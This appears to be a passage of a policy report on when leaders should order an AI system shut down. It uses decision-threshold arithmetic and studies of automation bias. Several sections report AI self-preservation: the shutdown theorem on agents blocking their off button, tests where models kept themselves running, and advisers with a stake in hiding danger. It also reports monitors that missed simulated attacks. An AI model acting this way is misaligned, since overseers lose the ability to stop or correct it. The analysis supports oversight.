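Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient, so only the ratio of B to H matters. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives an example at each extreme. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

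Launch on warning resembles the chemotherapy case. W is very large because launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, and B is small because launching early saves few lives, if any. With illustrative values of 1,000 for W and 50 for B, the threshold is 1,000/1,050, or about 95 per cent. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, Montoya and Kemp point out that an early launch doesn't change how many warheads land on the United States. They simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American missile silos, 10,000 times for each size of attack, and assumed that every Russian weapon worked. About 205 missiles survived the smallest attack and 102 the largest, and the United States would still have around 1,000 warheads on submarines. They argue that a president would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so launch on warning makes retaliation more likely only when the alarm is false.

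If they are right, B may be closer to 5 than 50, which would put the threshold at 99.5 per cent. Defenders of the policy reply that new technology could make the submarines vulnerable. Someone who believed that the whole deterrent depended on launching in time might set B at 1,000, which would lower the threshold to 50 per cent, the same odds Petrov gave. US government officials also criticised the policy over the risk of accidental launch, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019), but successive presidents kept it.

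For a shutdown, suppose the harm of acting needlessly (W) is 10, for a few days of lost service and some embarrassment, and the benefit of acting when the danger is real (B) is 990, because stopping the system in time prevents a catastrophe. Shutting down is then the better choice whenever the probability of real danger is above 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. At Petrov's even odds, launching has an expected gain of 25 and an expected loss of 500, while the shutdown has an expected gain of 495 and an expected loss of 5. The same doubt that is a good reason not to launch is therefore a good reason to shut down the AI system.

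These numbers are invented, and a leader would struggle to apply a threshold of 1 per cent in practice. If she acted every time the probability stood at exactly 1 per cent, she would be wrong 99 times out of 100. By the formula she would break even, because 99 needless shutdowns with a loss of 10 each equal the 990 that she saves once. But few politicians would stay in office through that many needless shutdowns, and engineers would probably start to question her orders well before she lost office. A realistic W would therefore include the damage to her practical authority as well as the lost service.

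OpenAI now has a rule that sets a low threshold for pausing a model's activity. Since August 2026, an alert that one of its models has probably crossed a critical security boundary goes at once to its safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company also wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic pause in a company's own test runs is much easier to defend than an automatic nuclear launch because a mistaken pause does so little harm.

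An AI adviser can estimate p, but it can't recommend an action without also assuming values for W and B. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) makes this point with test questions that omit how harmful one of the two mistakes would be. The correct answer is to report a probability, name the missing information and make no decision. A leader whose adviser recommends waiting should therefore ask how harmful it assumed a needless shutdown would be. She can't simply postpone the decision while she finds out, because the suspect system would keep running.

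She also needs to know which event p refers to. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails if the same harm enters both the probability and the benefit. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is out of control, and one in ten such cases ends in catastrophe. If p is the probability of loss of control, the average benefit of stopping the system is only 99 and the threshold is about 9 per cent, so she should act. But an adviser who compares the 1 per cent chance of catastrophe with that 9 per cent threshold will tell her to wait, because the adviser has discounted the catastrophe twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit.

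### What a leader can undo

W is low mostly because engineers can usually restart a model after shutting it down, whereas nobody can recall a missile. After the July incident, OpenAI paused its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then examined each workload and let some of them resume. It also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The company reported "great cost and delays", and many workloads had still not resumed by mid-August.

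The formula also assumes that no more information will arrive. A short pause can allow time to learn more, with less disruption than a full shutdown. In the nuclear case, a president can learn more by waiting for the first detonation before retaliating. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) includes this choice in its model.

In both settings, a careful leader would favour the course she can reverse later. That usually means waiting when a president faces a missile warning, and stopping the system when a leader faces a possible loss of control. Petrov's example therefore applies better to AI shutdown as a reason to choose the reversible course than as a general rule to distrust alarms.

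Waiting can make a shutdown less useful. *Will there be warning shots?*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book about the danger of superintelligent AI, argues that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that let people stop it at the last second. This is a prediction about systems far beyond the agents of July 2026, which left traces for weeks. But waiting can make a shutdown less useful even if the system is not superintelligent. Suppose a leader puts the danger at 5 per cent while B is still 990. That is well above her threshold of 1 per cent. If she waits until she is 60 per cent sure, and the system has by then copied itself so widely that B has fallen to 5, her threshold has risen to 67 per cent and the stronger evidence no longer justifies the order.

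### A source with a stake in the answer

Unlike a radar, which may break down but has nothing to gain from a particular reading, an AI system might have something to gain from what it reports. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own off button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. Even a well-meaning agent could have this preference if it thinks it can do more good by staying on. The theorem does not establish that real AI systems have such preferences, and the paper questions how much the theorem proves about the difficulty of shutdown.

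The possibility still affects how much a reassuring briefing should lower the leader's estimate of the danger. Suppose she begins with a 5 per cent probability of danger, her threshold for ordering a shutdown is 1 per cent, and her adviser never raises a false alarm. If the adviser misses one real danger in ten, an all-clear lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent, and she can wait. If it would hide nine real dangers in ten, an identical all-clear lowers the probability only to about 4.5 per cent, and she should still order the shutdown.

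Even an adviser with no stake may miss too many dangers. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each past the monitors ten times. According to Axios, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight attacks every time. If a monitor that misses half of all real dangers raised no alarm, the leader in this example would still put the chance of danger at 2.6 per cent, which is above her threshold.

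She would also find it harder to check the answer than the NORAD officers did with their independent radar data. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They know of no comparable measurement that AI experts would all accept as evidence of a dangerous system. It may also be unclear who or what caused the emergency. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played a National Security Council meeting about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible.

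### When other people rely on the target

A leader who orders an AI system stopped may lose the system that sorts her warnings, or one that her hospitals and armed forces use, whereas a president who launches missiles does not switch off the radar. If a hospital relies on the model to flag failing patients or check drug doses, cutting it off can kill people within hours, and restarting it the next day will not undo those deaths. W is then far higher than 10. If W and B are both 500, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

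A narrower order could cause less disruption. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product that Axios describes, lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account. Each of these steps has its own threshold of evidence. If stopping one suspicious agent would contain the danger, a leader might rightly do so at a 1 per cent probability that it was dangerous, but leave the hospitals connected until the evidence was much stronger.

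Armed forces also have the problem that an enemy may want the shutdown. Soldiers may die if they lose their targeting or supply software in the middle of a battle. If an enemy learned that an armed force would switch that software off on a 1 per cent suspicion, planting the suspicion would be an easy way to attack.

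## How could reliance on AI advisers weaken or distort a shutdown order?

A leader deciding on a shutdown compares how likely she thinks the danger is with how likely it would have to be to justify stopping the system (the action threshold). An AI adviser can prevent a justified order by making her estimate too low or her threshold too high. In the earlier example, stopping the system causes a loss of 10 whether or not the danger is real, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, and the action threshold is 1 per cent. If the true probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent, waiting has an expected loss of 50, and she should give the order.

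### Deference to a confident summary

An AI adviser can make a leader underestimate a risk without reporting anything false. Suppose three analysts assess a suspect system. Two put the chance of a loss of control at 1 per cent, and the third, who has read the network logs, puts it at 13 per cent, so the average is 5 per cent. The adviser writes that analysts consider a loss of control unlikely. That is accurate, and most readers would find it reassuring, but "unlikely" could mean either 0.5 per cent or 5 per cent. The leader would order a shutdown at 5 per cent but not at 0.5 per cent, so she will wait if she takes "unlikely" to mean the lower figure.

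Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers that omit uncertainty and reasoning give users a false sense of certainty. In *Computer says, "war"*, their introduction to a set of articles on AI and decisions to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) write that language models imitate deliberation so well that people credit them with judgement. They think this will deepen automation bias, and that leaders may end up merely endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor check. They also deny that such systems can reason at all, but their warning would apply even if the systems could, because deferring to a good adviser does just as much harm when it is wrong.

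People do not always act on advice they admire. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, yet gave no more or less to charity after talking to them. Experts can be even warier, as Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. In a workshop on an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the organisers offered participants an AI assistant that could propose military action. The participants immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did.

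Those experts knew they were dealing with a machine, but the officers who planned to intercept the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 apparently did not, because the chatbot's error reached them in an ordinary intelligence report. Deference to AI is therefore likely to be strongest among officials some way below the leader, such as a tired official who pastes an AI summary into a briefing. The leader's own scepticism about AI will not protect her from their deference.

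### Control of options and facts

Suppose a national warning centre sends the leader's office the 20 most serious alerts each day, and its AI adviser ranks them by the damage done so far. An AI system that has copied itself to another data centre has not damaged anything yet, so the alert about it ranks below one about a failed payment network and never reaches the leader. A contractor may have chosen that ranking method a year earlier, thinking of it as a technical setting. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "delegated infopolitik", meaning political choices built into a system's design, where commanders cannot see them.

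The options an AI adviser presents matter as much as the facts it reports. According to AI Frontiers, leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and many of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in its first days and were later dropped. A list that offers closer monitoring, a request to the company for more information, and a nationwide shutdown will steer most leaders to one of the first two. The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) calls the general problem "frame compression", meaning that AI narrows how people inside an organisation see a question before they begin to answer it.

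Human staffs have always narrowed leaders' options too. The planners who cut Carter's black book to a short menu left out most of what a president could do. Some selection also helps leaders. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry about the opposite failure, in which AI floods leaders with information during a crisis. Vold, in Erskine and Miller's collection, lists limiting and ranking the possible courses of action among the ways AI could improve strategic reasoning.

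The leader needs to be able to find out what the adviser left out. If she asks an aide why he dropped an option, he will usually remember. An AI adviser will give a fluent explanation, but it may not match what actually produced the ranking. It would be safer to have the AI attach the options it rejected and the next 20 alerts in its ranking, and to have a person read them. Even then, War on the Rocks points out that more analysis cannot settle which risks are acceptable, and that fast AI planning may leave people too little time to decide.

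### Loss of staff who can judge unaided

The NORAD officers could dismiss the false attack warning of November 1979 because they knew how to read the sensor data. An organisation that relies on AI advisers may stop employing such people or give them too little practice.

The research institute LawAI reports that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing video, now do work that used to take 2,000. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a study suggesting that continuous exposure to AI might "deskill" endoscopists. It raises the same concern about intelligence analysts and diplomats, who use AI most for the research and analysis that their jobs depend on. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat apply the concern to commanders and what the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. They argue that officers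 acquire this ability by exercising judgement repeatedly, and lose the chance to do so when they keep accepting a machine's recommendation.

The evidence is suggestive at best. An endoscopist repeats one visual task many times, whereas an official considering a shutdown may have to weigh contradictory reports about a system that may be out of control. The Maven figure measures how much work a small team can do, but it doesn't show what happened to the other 1,980 people. If the Pentagon had assigned even 50 of them to check the system's output, it might judge better than before.

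If AI advisers do the work of recognising a loss of control from the start, officials may never learn to do it themselves. This is more likely than officials losing an existing skill, because no government has a generation of officers who learned to do this without AI, as some Cold War officers learned to read radar. A leader could not correct the lack of skill during an emergency, since training people takes years.

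### The rising cost of stopping

Suppose that over three years a government builds an AI model into its warning centre, its military supply system and its tax offices, and that stopping the model now costs 100 instead of 10. The catastrophe would still cost 1,000, so the net benefit of stopping a real danger is 900, and the threshold is

p* = 100 / (100 + 900) = 10%

If the true danger is 5 per cent, waiting still has an expected loss of 50, but stopping now means a loss of 100, so a leader who would once have given the order will wait.

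Dependence differs from a misleading summary because nobody has deceived her and her arithmetic is right. If an adviser reports 5 per cent as 0.5 per cent, she wrongly decides against a shutdown even at the old cost of 10, and a better briefing would have prevented that mistake. If the cost has risen to 100, she will not order the shutdown even with a perfect briefing. Any mistake came earlier, when officials adopted the model for one task after another and nobody counted how each addition would affect a later shutdown.

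Moderate dependence and an overconfident adviser can together rule out a shutdown order, even if each alone would still allow one at some levels of danger, because their effects multiply. Suppose the adviser always reports a tenth of the true danger. At a cost of 10, the reported danger must be above 1 per cent to justify an order, so the true danger must be above 10 per cent. At a cost of 100, the reported danger must be above 10 per cent, which is impossible because the true danger would have to be above 100 per cent.

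Military rivalry increases what a government would lose by shutting down its AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but they also call carefully integrating AI into command and control "increasingly essential" for military strength. A government that follows this advice will give up more military strength with each shutdown, and the loss will matter most during a confrontation. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said his core concern about Anthropic was that military users might become too dependent on a single untrustworthy tool, according to Defense One (2026).

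If the suspect model also ran the warning centre, the leader would have trouble checking whether her order had worked.

Dependence can be reversed, however. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that heavy delegation could gradually erode human control, but stress that delegation alone does not do so while people keep real decision rights and can replace the system. In the example, if a second model from another company could take over the essential work within an hour, stopping the first might cost 20. The threshold would then fall to 2 per cent, and a 5 per cent danger would again justify the order.

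### Attachment to a familiar system

People may also resist stopping a system because they are used to it. This makes a shutdown feel like a greater loss to the leader and her staff, even if the public would lose very little. If the real loss is 10 but feels to them like 60, they will act as though the threshold were 6 per cent and leave the system running when the danger is 5 per cent.

*Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, a Springer Nature Communities post by a researcher named Kim, argues that closeness grows out of use, with trust developing as people use a system rather than before they start. Kim cites two of their own studies, one of 301 American adults and one of 234 university students in Singapore. The American study was cross-sectional, observing people at a single time, so it is weak evidence about whether use or closeness came first. The Singapore study followed students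 over time and found that habitual use predicted growing attachment. Neither study involved officials or emergencies.

The post's most useful idea is "reactivation resistance", people's ability to keep a system off after they shut it down. Ordering a shutdown takes a moment, but the pressure to reverse it grows every day as work piles up and staff ask for their tools back. A leader might overcome her attachment to the system and order the shutdown, then give in three days later, before anyone has found out what went wrong.

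Familiarity can also help. Chivvis and Kavanagh think hands-on experience may decide whether AI helps or harms in a crisis, because people learn where a system fails by using it. Staff who have used an adviser for two years may be the first to notice that it is behaving oddly. Attachment probably has little influence on the decision to stop a dangerous system, but more on how soon to restart it. It may also matter more for a leader who consults a chatbot personally than for one who reads briefings. The TIME article excerpted by Goddard describes Donald Trump as marvelling at what AI can do.

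### Advisers that err together

A careful leader might ask three agencies for separate assessments, but they may all give her the same one if their AI advisers are built on the same model.

Suppose she initially puts the probability of danger at 5 per cent and should order a shutdown if it is above 1 per cent. Each adviser misses half of all real dangers but never raises a false alarm. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a real danger only one time in eight. Three all-clears then bring the probability down to about 0.65 per cent, and she can wait. If they share a model and miss exactly the same dangers, the second and third all-clears add no information, so the probability stays at about 2.6 per cent. She should then order the shutdown, even though the three briefings could be word for word the same as in the first case.

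Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the problem "algorithmic monoculture" and expect it to hide novelty and deception in particular, because people with different habits of mind might notice them. An enemy, or a misbehaving AI system, could also exploit the monoculture's single set of blind spots.

Rivalry between intelligence agencies might prevent this. Erskine and Miller write that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them jealous of one another, which will probably develop and use their own AI systems. A president could then receive competing assessments. They see this mainly as an extra burden in a crisis, but it could be a safeguard for a shutdown, because the leader would at least know there was something to ask about. It would work only if the systems differed enough, and even rival agencies may buy from the same company.

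Human advisers also make shared mistakes, as Kennedy's did about the Soviet forces in Cuba. AI advisers would worsen this problem only if they replaced sources that had been independent. Before relying on a second opinion, a leader's staff should find out which underlying model produced it and which raw reports it used.

### Blurred responsibility

An all-clear from an AI adviser makes a leader easier to blame for ordering a shutdown than for waiting. If she overrides the adviser and stops a harmless system, she alone is responsible for ignoring the analysis, but if she waits and a catastrophe follows, she can point out that the best available adviser had rated the danger as low. If there is in fact a 5 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, a shutdown would turn out to be unnecessary 19 times out of 20, so a leader who mainly wants to avoid blame will wait.

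Erskine and Miller fear that people will treat AI systems as if they could bear responsibility, and so let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". An interview in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes a related danger in military targeting, that AI will serve as a "permission structure" for which nobody is accountable. Both sources mainly discuss leaders who use force too easily. In a shutdown, the leader would instead be getting permission to do nothing, which attracts less attention at the time than using force.

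The law does not transfer her responsibility to a machine, and AI may even make it easier to establish who knew what. If somebody preserves the prompts and answers, they would provide a fuller record than a conversation in a corridor. But AI could also displace the minutes and memos that later inquiries rely on, as Logan, another contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, worries it will.

Blurred responsibility can also help a hesitant leader to act. If the adviser recommends a shutdown that proves needless, the leader can share the blame. Blurred responsibility therefore favours whatever the adviser recommends, and it will work against shutdown only if advisers tend to reassure leaders.

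### An adviser with a stake in the answer

In tests, some AI models have acted to keep themselves or other models running. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that this could happen without malice or fear, because continuing to run may help a system complete its task. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI will not necessarily resist intervention.

People may also have a stake in the decision, such as a company that supplies both the adviser and the suspect model, or the agency that owns the adviser. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect AI systems to reflect their developers' assumptions, and they expect the best-funded departments to develop the strongest systems. If the defence ministry's adviser assesses a model that the armed forces depend on, it may give great weight to what the forces would lose in a shutdown.

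Leaders have always taken advice from people with interests to defend. Kennedy knew that LeMay ran the air force and could allow for that when LeMay recommended bombing. Similarly, a leader who knows that a shutdown would hurt an AI adviser's maker should give little weight to the adviser's reassurance and a great deal to its alarm, since an alarm goes against the maker's interest. If a rival company made the adviser, she should give little weight to its alarm and a great deal to its reassurance.

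A leader can correct for an adviser's bias only if she knows which way it leans. LeMay's views were famous, but a model's bias may be unknown even to its developers, and may appear only on the rare question of whether to stop it or a similar system. Years of good advice on trade and weather would not show whether the model is biased on that question, so it would be wiser not to ask it at all. Of all these risks, this one has the least evidence from real decisions, but it is also among the easiest to prevent, because a government can choose an adviser before any emergency that has a different developer and a different underlying model from the systems it may have to judge.

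### False alarms and needless shutdowns

An AI adviser can also overstate the danger. If the true danger is 0.5 per cent and the adviser reports 5 per cent, the leader will spend 10 on a shutdown to avoid an expected loss of 5, which leaves her worse off by 5. If the true danger is 5 per cent and the adviser reports 0.5 per cent, she saves 10 by waiting but takes on an expected loss of 50, which leaves her worse off by 40. With these numbers, understating the danger tenfold does eight times as much harm as overstating it tenfold.

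That favours a sensitive adviser, but only up to a point. Suppose the adviser catches every real danger but also raises an alarm in half of all safe cases. If she starts from a 5 per cent probability of danger, an alarm raises it to only 9.5 per cent. She should still act if stopping costs 10. But if dependence has raised the cost to 100, that probability is below the 10 per cent threshold, so the adviser's warnings can never justify an order from that starting point, and she may stop reading them.

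Other people can cause false alarms with faked media. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's exercise, a fake video showed Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. The organisers thought that even after officials had shown the video was false, public anger might limit what they could do. A convincing fake of an AI system shutting down a hospital could create the same pressure, and would reach the public and the leader's AI adviser at about the same time. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

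### Advice that confirms what a leader wants

A leader may also want a particular answer from an AI adviser. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may reinforce a leader's existing beliefs by returning them to her "with the authority of objective analysis". A president who is proud of a national AI programme might ask why a reported loss of control is exaggerated, while one who dislikes the AI company's owner might ask for evidence that its model is dangerous. Each would probably get a competent memo supporting that view. Whether the president ordered a shutdown would then depend on what she had wanted before the emergency, but the decision would appear to rest on analysis.

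This argument is compatible with AI Frontiers' view that self-confident politicians will not blindly obey a machine. It may even be stronger if that view is right, because a leader who trusts her own judgement has good reason to enjoy an adviser that agrees with her, even if she has little reason to defer to one that contradicts her.

Experiments give the warning mixed support. Chatbots tend to flatter users. A study of 11 leading models in *Science*, reported by the trade publication TechTarget, found that they affirmed users' conduct 49 per cent more often than people did. Yet *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that flattering advice made people's choices more alike, not more divided, and participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) most often chose an adviser that shared their values but disagreed with their decision. Ordinary participants have less at stake than a president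 whose programme is in trouble, so these findings may not apply to leaders. If AI advice does make choices more alike, a cabinet whose members have all consulted a chatbot may argue less than it should.

An AI adviser's prior beliefs can bias its advice, as can the leader's wishes. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents that choose their own methods of analysis lean towards conclusions that fit what they already believed. Asking a neutral question would not remove this bias.

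Powerful people also get flattery from humans, and TechTarget notes that senior executives hear little disagreement from their staff. But others in the room can recognize an aide's flattery and discount it. Officials could do the same with AI advice if they saw the question that produced it. When Bryson shows an AI-generated picture in a talk, she prints the prompt and the name of the system on the slide, and she thinks leaders should generally follow that practice. A minister who saw that the president had asked for reasons not to worry could take that into account when judging the answer.

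### The case that AI advice strengthens leaders

A leader without an AI adviser will often get advice late, from people who have missed something. OpenAI's own staff saw part of what their agents were doing in May 2026 but did not grasp its importance until July. AI is good at connecting small signals across a great deal of material, which the staff failed to do. Another contributor to The Foreign Service Journal, a diplomat who worked in Iraq, saw in 2013 how scattered signs could hide the rise of ISIS. The diplomat remembers wishing during crises for a system that could quickly turn engineering data into usable assessments, and expected it to reduce uncertainty and free people to think about strategy and safety.

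AI advisers could also improve the debate among officials. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that AI could attack the preferred plan, propose ideas nobody had raised, and check that officials had considered every main alternative. It could counter the habit of fixating on the first option proposed. Telling a president that his favourite AI project may be out of control puts an official's career at risk, a risk an AI adviser does not face. Vold adds that AI does not get tired or frightened, which could matter a good deal in an emergency in the middle of the night.

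In a warning from the same workshop, one participant compared having an AI system at a national security meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Analysts who think the system knows everything may hesitate to contradict it, and groupthink would then form around its advice. Much depends on what officials ask it to do. It may end the discussion if asked to recommend a plan, but will usually widen it if asked to argue against one.

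An adviser could make a shutdown order easier to give by finding better options. Suppose the leader could either do nothing or stop a whole model, which would do 10 units of harm. The adviser then finds a way to stop only the suspect agents, which would do 2. If that would prevent the same catastrophe, the threshold for acting falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the leader can act on much weaker evidence.

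Some lawyers expect AI to give presidents more power, perhaps too much. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) discusses a model centred on the Oval Office and cites legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who identifies five ways AI will concentrate presidential power. A president who can search the agencies' raw reports herself depends less on what they choose to send her. She would also find out sooner if officials were quietly delaying her order. This would strengthen her practical authority, but it would also remove a check that people may want on a bad order.

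Leaders are reluctant to give up such power, and AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined than elected ones to hand decisions to anyone. In China, one man holds the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. Elected leaders who handed decisions to AI would face a public that distrusts it, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time.

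This argument is convincing about leaders openly giving up authority, since no president is likely to announce that a chatbot will decide whether to stop an AI system. It is less convincing about summaries, rankings and missing staff, because a leader can lose practical authority through these without feeling that she has given any up.

### When each effect should dominate

The threshold example can show roughly how much dependence a faster warning is worth. Suppose the chance of harm is 5 per cent, and that without an AI adviser the leader would hear of the danger six hours later, when a shutdown could prevent only half of the harm. Acting late would bring an expected loss of 35, with 10 from the shutdown and 25 from the harm it came too late to prevent. If an adviser warns her in time, the only loss is from the shutdown itself. If reliance on AI has raised that loss to 20, she is still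 better off with the adviser. If it has raised it to 40, she will still order the shutdown, but she would have been better off without the adviser. Above 50, the loss from a shutdown exceeds the expected harm, so she will not give the order even with the early warning.

The break-even point of 35 is based on invented numbers and excludes the adviser's benefits on ordinary days. But it suggests that AI advice should do more good than harm when it brings the warning much sooner and the government can still stop the suspect system with little disruption. It should do more harm than good when the adviser saves little time, or when the government depends so heavily on the suspect system that an early warning cannot change the decision.

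The effect on a leader also depends on whether the adviser raises an alarm or gives an all-clear. An alarm draws attention to evidence that people can check, so even a mediocre adviser can help by raising one, whereas an all-clear usually ends the search for problems. AI advice is therefore most likely to strengthen a leader when it adds alarms to those that human staff and other sensors already raise. It is most likely to weaken her when the main reason to believe nothing is wrong is that the AI hasn't raised an alarm.

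MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* found that some executives rejected AI recommendations to keep control, while those who habitually postponed decisions were happy to hand over the responsibility. In an AI emergency, a sceptic may ignore a true alarm. A leader who tends to postpone decisions is in more danger from a false reassurance, because it supports her existing preference for waiting.

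The balance of benefits and risks may also change over time. In the first months after a government adopts an AI adviser, it gets faster warnings and better lists of options while its experienced staff are still there and its old procedures still work. Dependence on the adviser, attachment to it and loss of skills take years to develop. A successful early trial would therefore be weak evidence of how the same government would handle a shutdown five years later, unless it had kept people in practice and periodically tested whether it could work with the system switched off.

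## What do experiments and exercises show about people who take machine advice?

Psychologists began studying how people use machine advice long before leaders could consult a chatbot, and much of the early work concerned aircraft cockpits. Most of the experiments used students or members of the public, and a few used professionals. Senior officials appear only in crisis exercises, which have no comparison group. The findings therefore apply more directly to the staff who watch for warnings and write briefings than to the leader who reads them.

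### False prompts and silent machines

Automation bias can lead people to do something wrong because a machine prompted it (an error of commission), or to ignore a real problem because the machine gave no prompt (an error of omission). Omissions matter more for a shutdown, because missing a loss of control usually does far more harm than shutting down needlessly.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka compared 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. All of them had instruments, and half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions, which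 the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average.

The aid still did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. People can evidently doubt a machine and do better with it on average, yet still stop looking for events it fails to report. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

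Medical students made the same mistakes when prescribing drugs. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 students near the end of their degrees to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each list of drugs contained one that was dangerous for that patient. Without computer alerts, the students missed the error in 49.1 per cent of cases. They missed it in 8.3 per cent of cases when the software flagged it, and in 77.8 per cent when the software failed to. They could open a reliable drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them to check it. When the software raised a false alarm about a safe drug, the students left that drug out in 64.3 per cent of cases.

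These figures allow a rough estimate of how good an aid has to be. If it flags a share r of the real errors, its users will miss this percentage of them:

8.3r + 77.8(1 − r)

By this estimate, an aid that catches more than about 41 per cent of errors would leave fewer undetected than the 49.1 per cent missed without an aid. One that catches 90 per cent would leave about 15 per cent undetected. This supports the view that AI advisers would help leaders overall, but an adviser that performs well on average could still perform badly on losses of control, which matter most here. If it catches 90 per cent of ordinary threats but only 20 per cent of losses of control, staff who rely on it as these students did would miss about 64 per cent of the losses of control, compared with 49 per cent without the adviser. The estimate assumes that people rely equally on good and bad aids, which is probably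 not quite true. But staff could hardly adjust their reliance for losses of control, because these have been too rare for anyone to know how many the adviser would catch.

Professional experience gives limited protection against following wrong machine advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots on simulated flights who received a false computer message that an engine was on fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. A leader's assurance that she would never act on an AI summary alone is therefore weak evidence of what she would do.

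Attempts to correct automation bias have done more to stop people following an aid's false instructions than to help them notice events it fails to report. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that working with a partner reduced neither kind of error, although the partner also had sums to do. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made no difference. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced the average number of false instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unreported events they missed. If officials respond in the same way, a course on automation bias would prevent some needless shutdowns but few failures to order a necessary one.

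Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected signals that had never appeared. An inquiry into a missed shutdown could have the same problem if it relied on officials' memories of what they had checked.

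In one of Skitka's experiments, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed. For half the students, the computer warned of overheating and recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges looked normal. For the rest, the gauges showed overheating while the computer reported no problem. A shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. The students showed no general preference for either source. They chose to shut down in about two-thirds of cases, whichever source had raised the alarm, and were more likely to do so when failing to act might release radioactivity.

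This is the most encouraging of the early results for anyone worried about shutdown. People who see an alarm and an all-clear side by side tend to take the alarm seriously, even when the all-clear comes from a computer. Skitka inferred that automation bias arises mainly because people do not look for other evidence, and less because they discount evidence they have seen. Lyell and colleagues point to other studies in which people looked at all the evidence and still made the error, so her explanation is probably incomplete. It still suggests a simple precaution, putting any conflicting raw report on the same page as the AI adviser's all-clear. But the students were answering a questionnaire, with no company pressing them to wait and no risk of being blamed for a blackout.

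### Who defers to a machine, and who does not

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a much larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

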